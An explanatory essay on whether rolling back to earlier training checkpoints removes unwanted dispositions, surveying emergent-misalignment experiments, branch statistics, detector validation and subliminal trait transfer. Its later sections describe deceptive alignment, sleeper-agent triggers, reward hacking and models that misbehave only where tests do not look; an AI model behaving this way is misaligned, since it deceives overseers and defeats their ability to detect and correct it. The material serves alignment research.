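Changing the learning rate gave mixed results. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task skill.

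Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. The few apparent examples shrank as they tested the models on more questions. Financial advice may resemble the medical case, in which the task and the misalignment were hard to separate, though the studies also used different models and measures.

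A checkpoint can pass a test and still have the disposition. A small change may not reach statistical significance, and a larger one may show only in unusual circumstances. Schreiber and Goldstein checked for this by giving the models instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, such as telling them to be evil.

Under that instruction, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the model trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). In Qwen3-235B, the early checkpoint gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time under several hostile instructions, nearly as often as the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and about twice as often as the secure-code model (21% to 27%). Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Qwen3-235B it mainly kept the change from showing in ordinary use. A team that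 resumed from the Qwen checkpoint would start with some of the misalignment already in the weights.

### Inherited and redrawn dispositions

A resumed run keeps whatever the model had learned by the checkpoint. Anything the model learned later is lost, and the rest of the training recipe may or may not produce it again. It is hard to tell which dispositions formed before the checkpoint and which formed after.

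Even the two experiments that repeatedly fine-tuned a finished base model seem to conflict. Chang and colleagues' models kept nearly the same pattern of refusals, while McCoy and colleagues' BERT branches scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on one type of question. The training data may explain the difference. Chang and colleagues' post-training included many examples of refusals, so every copy learned to refuse, and the base model mostly determined the exceptions. BERT's training data did little to separate grammar from word matching, so each branch could learn to rely on either during fine-tuning. Each branch also started with a new random output layer, which may have added variation.

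Inheritance builds up gradually during pretraining. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that predict text one character at a time. They started branches at different points and gave each the remaining data in a different order. They then compared how much the finished branches disagreed with how much fully separate runs did. Their measure is the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their pooled predictions, which is zero if the models all predict the same thing. If training runs for T steps and the branches start at step b, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

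0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

| Share of training before the branch | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

The first half of training therefore determines more than half of the difference between runs, but branches that start late still differ somewhat. The earliest branches in the experiment started after 0.5% of training and the latest after 62.5%, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula must also fail at the very end of training, because branches that start there have no time left to diverge.

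Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured average predictions, and no comparable experiment exists for refusals. If refusals followed the same curve, those of two models that shared the first half of pretraining would correlate at about 0.92, between the 0.81 for separate runs and the 0.98 for a shared base model. This is a rough guess, because a disposition may form suddenly or depend on a few rare passages.

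Some inherited differences don't show at the rewind point. Lu and colleagues' web-text and safety-text branches refused about equally often until preference training made their refusal rates diverge. Reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, had the same effect. Both branches reached 59% accuracy on the task, but refusals fell by 16.9 percentage points in the web-text branch and by only 6.1 in the safety-text branch.

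The model's internal activity may reveal part of such a predisposition. Zhang and colleagues recorded how models processed test questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and used the recordings to predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The starting model thus partly determined which questions would get misaligned answers, and the fine-tuning data determined the rest.

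The starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text. Wang and colleagues took two versions of o3-mini, one with ordinary safety training and one without, and rewarded both for giving bad answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. When they fine-tuned two such versions of GPT-4o on prewritten bad answers, safety training made little difference.

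Later training can also remove an inherited disposition. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment on their tests. But a model can pass ordinary tests and still behave badly in other circumstances, as Schreiber and Goldstein showed using hostile instructions.

A disposition can return in a rerun even if it was absent from the checkpoint. Emergent misalignment from medical advice formed entirely after fine-tuning began, so a team that returned to the original model would inherit none of it. But if the team then repeated the training on the same advice, the misalignment would almost certainly return, because this training produced it in all 12 models. With insecure code, returning to the original model and repeating the training would have a real chance of avoiding misalignment in some models and very little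 chance in others.

All of these fine-tuning experiments used data or rewards that the researchers had chosen to cause bad behaviour. A disposition that appears unexpectedly in a large production model may have a weaker or more complicated cause, and how likely it is to recur could be quite different. Researchers have not yet measured that likelihood for traits such as flattery or deception by repeatedly training models of that size with the same recipe.

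## What a rollback can undo when the cause is unknown

A team that discovers an unwanted disposition in a large model has to decide how far to roll back and what to change before resuming training, often without knowing the cause. Whether the disposition returns depends on where that cause is.

### Where the cause can lie

The cause may be in the training that comes after the checkpoint. If the reward function gives flattery higher scores, or the fine-tuning data contain bad medical advice, the resumed run will use the same reward or data, and the disposition will tend to return.

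Alternatively, the recipe may allow several outcomes, and the original run happened to reach a bad one, perhaps because a single rollout found a rare exploit. A rerun may then avoid the problem without any fix.

The disposition may also have formed before the checkpoint. Every branch then inherits it, or inherits a predisposition that later training brings out.

| Where the cause lies | Same checkpoint, same recipe | Same checkpoint, changed recipe | Earlier checkpoint, same recipe |
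|---|---|---|---|
| In the recipe after the checkpoint | Usually returns | Usually goes, if the change removes the cause | Usually returns |
| In chance after the checkpoint | May return | May return | May return |
| In training before the checkpoint | Usually returns | Usually returns | Returns if the recipe caused it, may not if chance did |

Real failures won't always fit one row. When a reward is flawed but its exploit is hard to find, the failure depends on both the fault in the recipe and luck in finding the exploit.

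### Branches from several checkpoints

A team can tell these cases apart by starting several branches from each of several checkpoints. Suppose a disposition arose by chance at some unknown step. Branches from before that step develop it 30% of the time, and branches from after it show it 95% of the time, since later training occasionally removes it. If the team starts five branches from one checkpoint and all five show the disposition, the probability of that result is

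0.30⁵ ≈ 0.2% if the checkpoint comes before the origin

0.95⁵ ≈ 77% if it comes after

The result is about 318 times as likely if the checkpoint comes after the origin as if it comes before. Each recurrence multiplies the odds that the checkpoint comes after the origin by 3.2, and each clean branch divides them by 14. Four recurrences in five branches still favour "after", but only by about 7 to 1.

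Running five branches from every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to test the middle checkpoint first and then keep halving the stretch that could contain the origin. If the origin could lie in any of eight intervals, this takes three rounds of five branches, or 15 in total, compared with 35 for testing all seven checkpoints between the intervals.

Five recurrences from a late checkpoint could mean that the model had already acquired the disposition or that the recipe produces it. To tell which, the team can resume from that checkpoint with different data or rewards. If the disposition persists, it was probably there already. If it disappears in most branches, the removed part of the recipe was probably responsible. The team can also resume from earlier checkpoints with the original recipe. If the failure recurs much less often from one checkpoint than from a later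 one, a chance event between them probably mattered, since a reliable cause in the data would have affected the earlier branches too. If recurrence stays high all the way back, the recipe is the most likely cause.

Clean branches give only an upper limit. If the true recurrence probability is r, then n independent branches all stay clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

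r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% for ten branches. Bringing it down to 5% takes 59 clean branches, and 1% takes 299.

These calculations assume that the branches differ, so each should have its own data order or at least its own noise. Every branch must also run through the later stages that reveal the disposition. That may be practical for a fine-tuning run of 40 steps, but hardly for branches that start in the middle of pretraining.

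### When a clean test is not enough

Counting recurrences assumes that the team can recognise the failure when it sees it. Suppose instead that a test catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 reruns with a recurrence probability of 50%, 500 are bad and 50 of those pass, while 475 of the 500 good ones pass. A model that passes is therefore bad with a probability of 50/525, or about 10%. At a recurrence probability of 95%, 950 reruns are bad and 95 pass, but only 47.5 good ones do. A passing model is now bad 67% of the time, although the test is exactly the same. In general,

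P(bad | pass) = 0.10 · r / [0.10 · r + 0.95 · (1 − r)]

Developers can respond to a failed test by discarding the model and rerunning training until a model passes. The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* defends this against the objection that it amounts to training on the test. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. If developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, misaligned models probably learn to pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If they train without the penalty and discard every model that fails, the chance rises to 50%. Only 18% of models would pass, so developers would need about 5.6 attempts on average to get one.

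Discarding the models that fail a test leaves a biased sample of bad ones. Suppose nine out of ten bad models misbehave openly, and the tenth does so only in circumstances that the test doesn't cover. All the bad models that pass will then have the hidden form. Running the same test again won't find them, and the team may feel safer than before. A different test with the same accuracy would lower the 67% to 17%, but only if its blind spots are unrelated to those of the first.

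The number of attempts is evidence too. Say a team thinks it equally likely that its recipe has a recurrence probability of 50% or 95%. Here is what it should conclude when a model finally passes:

| First pass on attempt | Probability that recurrence is 95% | Probability that the passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% |
| 3 | 47% | 36% |
| 5 | 74% | 52% |
| 7 | 90% | 61% |

A model that passes on the seventh attempt is almost three times as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Each failure is evidence that the cause is something the attempts share, so a long series of failures is a reason to change the training recipe instead of rerunning it.

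*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that even when attempts use different ideas, one failure should lower confidence in the rest, because the same people thought of them using the same knowledge and much the same data. The reply recommends using failed runs to find out which ideas are bad over simply trying again. It adds that a developer might be willing to throw away a few runs at $10 billion each, but not a hundred.

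The reply disputes the advice never to train on a test. In odds form,

odds of a good model after passing = (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models) × odds before testing

Training on the test usually worsens the ratio in brackets, but it may also produce more good models. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than the 50% they get from discarding failures, even if the test became worthless. It is unknown whether any real test works like this. According to the reply, it is probably more plausible early in training, when the model's values may still be open to change and the model is less able to fake a result. This is a reason for a team choosing a rewind point to test intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model.

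None of this makes up for a weak test or a training recipe that rarely produces aligned models. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Path dependence and deceptive models

Behavioural tests are weakest against deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that ordinary training tends to produce such models, with separate arguments for the case where path dependence is high and the case where it is low.

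Both assume training so demanding that the model must understand exactly what its developers want. Several kinds of model would then do equally well in training: one with the developers' goals built in, one that aims to find out what the developers want and do it, and a deceptive one that uses the same understanding for its own ends.

If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on which kind of model training reaches first. Early on, a model has only rough goals that correlate with reward, such as moving right in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge. Training would have to refine these into the developers' goals before the model learns how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because improvements to the model's goals and to its understanding of training both have diminishing returns and will tend to advance together. Teaching the model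 to defer to its developers requires a precise specification of whom or what to defer to, and every error reduces reward.

Turning a rough goal into a long-term one is a much shorter step. A model that wants coins for all time, and knows it is in training, has a reason to do whatever earns reward now and collect coins later. Its goal then no longer affects its training score, so training no longer corrects that goal.

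If path dependence is low, training tends to reach a simple solution whatever happens along the way. A deceptive model may be simpler than one with the developers' goals, because those goals may take a lot of information to specify and a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Deception requires some extra reasoning, so favouring fast computation in training would make it less likely. Hubinger doubts this will help much, because models chosen for doing the least computation generalise poorly.

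Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data generalised differently, and repeated reinforcement learning runs with the same setup can succeed or fail. But networks that train on arithmetic for long enough eventually settle on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence. The later measurements of refusals fit neither extreme, since models from separate pretraining runs shared many, but far from all, of their failures.

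Hubinger expects deception under both high and low path dependence, but the advice for a rollback differs. With high path dependence, a team could return to a period when the model's rough goals were still open to correction and train differently from there. Checks made during training are also more useful, because a property the model has halfway through will probably last. With low path dependence, going further back gains nothing because the same recipe would lead to the same kind of model, so the team would have to change what training favours.

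Hubinger measures the problem in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a deceptive model. At 10 bits the odds are 1,024 to 1, so a team would need about a thousand reruns to expect one model that isn't deceptive. Passing the test from the previous calculation lowers the odds by 3.2 bits, to about 108 to 1. The real reduction would be smaller, because a deceptive model should pass more than a tenth of the time. At 10,000 bits, reruns would be pointless. Hubinger says the true number is unclear.

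In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is less sure that training leads there. He also points out that the path may not matter. If training strongly favors one kind of model and can always reach it, enough training erases the effects of whatever came before. A deceptive model might form early and then gradually turn into one that just seeks reward, because that takes less reasoning. The reverse could happen if training favors simple goals more than it favors less reasoning.

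Where the path does matter, Carlsmith describes two routes to a deceptive model. On one, the model forms an ambitious long-term goal for unrelated reasons, and the goal begins to motivate deception once the model understands that it is in training. A rollback is more promising on this route because, before it has that understanding, a model with a bad goal will pursue it openly, and developers can notice and penalise it. A team would therefore want to rewind to before that point and test for bad goals there. Carlsmith lists several obstacles. Developers may not know when that point was, or may not think of the right goals to test for. A model that has read most of the internet may be close to understanding that it is in training before any fine-tuning begins, and the goal may also form after the model understands this.

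On the other route, training itself creates the deceptive goal because this is the easiest way to raise reward. Removing bad goals at the rewind point would then not be enough, because the resumed training would create new ones. Carlsmith's main doubt is whether gradient descent can reach a deceptive goal in small steps, since it moves the weights in a direction only if a tiny move that way already improves the score. In Hubinger's example, the model goes from wanting coins for a limited time to wanting them with no time limit in one jump, and it isn't obvious that wanting coins for slightly longer would earn slightly more reward.

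It also matters which other goals are closest to the one the model has learned. A model that has learned to collect round gold objects may be as close to the intended goal of collecting gold coins as it is to wanting round gold objects forever. But so many long-term goals would motivate deception that one of them is probably nearby. Carlsmith does not consider the question settled. The objection about small steps seems to me a strong explanation of why a rerun might avoid the same failure, but it gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

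### Rewinding or training the behaviour away

Instead of rewinding, a team can keep the faulty model and train it to behave better. This keeps the work done since the checkpoint and doesn't require knowing when the problem began. It can also change dispositions that every available checkpoint already has. Hubinger worries that a deceptive model may respond to such training by becoming more careful about when it misbehaves rather than less deceptive, because that is the smaller change.

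Corrective training works well on ordinary tests. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as tutoring in medicine, which made them misaligned more broadly. They then fine-tuned each model on good answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task. Most combinations reduced the rate of misaligned answers on a broad set of prompts to near zero, even when the good answers were unrelated to the original harmful ones.

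Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model review whether its own answers were ethical. Whenever it judged an answer unethical, training pushed the model towards a better one. This restored good behaviour from every checkpoint of a run that had made the model misaligned. But the misalignment was mild. The model's final alignment score was 85 out of 100 without any countermeasure and 91 with the method.

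Kolář also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. The self-review found nothing to correct while the trigger was absent, but once it was present, the method detected the bad behaviour and trained it away. This kind of corrective training can only work on behaviour that it brings out.

A disposition can come to depend on context without anyone planting a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of a helpful, harmless assistant. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without that request. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to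 each, three seeds). But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so returning to the model from before the insecure-code training would have removed the misalignment that remained after 10,000 corrective examples.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested diluting the bad data, which a team might try after a rewind because it is easier than finding and deleting them. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python format, the rate was 22.3%. In another test, a fifth of the examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model answered the usual questions well, but 8.7% of its answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

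Some developers leave the bad examples in place and add an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable. This method, inoculation prompting, also suppressed misalignment on standard tests in most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, but prompts that looked like the instruction could still bring some of it out. Less misalignment generally remained when the model trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. These models aren't necessarily deceptive in Hubinger's sense. They may only have learned to behave differently in different contexts, but a team that relies on a standard test would still be misled.

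Correcting a model doesn't protect it from the same cause later, so if the faulty part of the recipe is still ahead, it can undo the correction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a misaligned model that became aligned again within 40 examples and at first seemed to resist a second attempt to misalign it. When the researchers controlled for the distribution of the data, the second attempt succeeded.

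A failed run can also help to prevent the next failure. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) start from a pair of models that a rollback would provide anyway, one from before the harmful fine-tuning and one from after it:

1. They compare the two models' internal activity and list the features (recurring patterns in that activity) that changed most.
2. They strengthen or weaken each feature artificially, and keep those that can both cause misalignment in the good model and reduce it in the bad one.
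3. They return to the good model and repeat the fine-tuning with a penalty, which grows with the square of any shift in these features towards misalignment.

On average across six kinds of harmful data, the penalty reduced misalignment outside the narrow task by 93% and performance on the task by about 4%. The misalignment came back with prolonged training, apparently through other features. A team can use this approach without knowing which data caused the problem, but it needs a test that shows the problem clearly enough to find the features behind it.

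### Data written by the faulty model

Restoring earlier weights does not remove text that the faulty model has already written. Developers often reuse model outputs as fine-tuning examples, as pairs of better and worse answers, or as pretraining text. The K2-Horizon team produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining alone. If the faulty model's text stays in the training data, the resumed run may learn the same fault from it.

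OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models picked up a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. An optional personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere in ChatGPT.

The reward for the Nerdy style favoured answers with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own text helped it spread, because some rewarded answers containing goblins became fine-tuning data and made the next model more likely to use the word. The company found many examples with such creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

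OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor. Repeating its fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint would have trained it on the same examples again. OpenAI does not report a run with only the reward or only the data removed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

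A word filter can find mentions of goblins, but some dispositions may pass through data that show no sign of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the rest. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too, which researchers call subliminal learning.

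Carefully editing the training text doesn't necessarily stop a teacher model from passing its traits to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases of other text. A teacher that liked dolphins raised the student's preference for them by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's own, so a team that checks only for the original problem could miss related ones.

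Misalignment can spread in the same way. Askin and colleagues misaligned a teacher model and used it to train a student that started from the same original model. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored each token. So deleting the faulty model's writing is not enough if the model also serves as a teacher in later training. Askin and colleagues also cite a production case in which developers filtered out the episodes of reward hacking, but the model trained on the rest still became misaligned.

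How much this matters for a rollback depends on how similar the two models are. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small Pythia models through lists of numbers, with many different training settings. They counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference:

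| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A branch resumed from a recent checkpoint is nearly a copy of the faulty model, so it is probably close to the top row. A model pretrained again with a new seed would be closer to the bottom. Resuming from a recent checkpoint therefore saves the most work but also leaves the model most open to whatever the old data carry.

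Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter). It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million. The risk to a large model from data with no visible trace of the disposition is hard to estimate. The goblins are better evidence of what can happen in production, though their trace was easy to see.

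Leftover data can also mislead a team that is using branches to find the origin. If the faulty model's text stays in the recipe, branches from well before the origin may develop the disposition too, and the team will conclude that its original recipe was at fault. The team should remove that text before starting the branches. It needs a record of which checkpoint wrote each text, so that it can delete by author and also catch text that looks innocent. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* likewise suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote them. When the origin is uncertain, the safer cutoff is the last checkpoint whose branches usually stay clean, and the team can use that checkpoint to write the replacement text.
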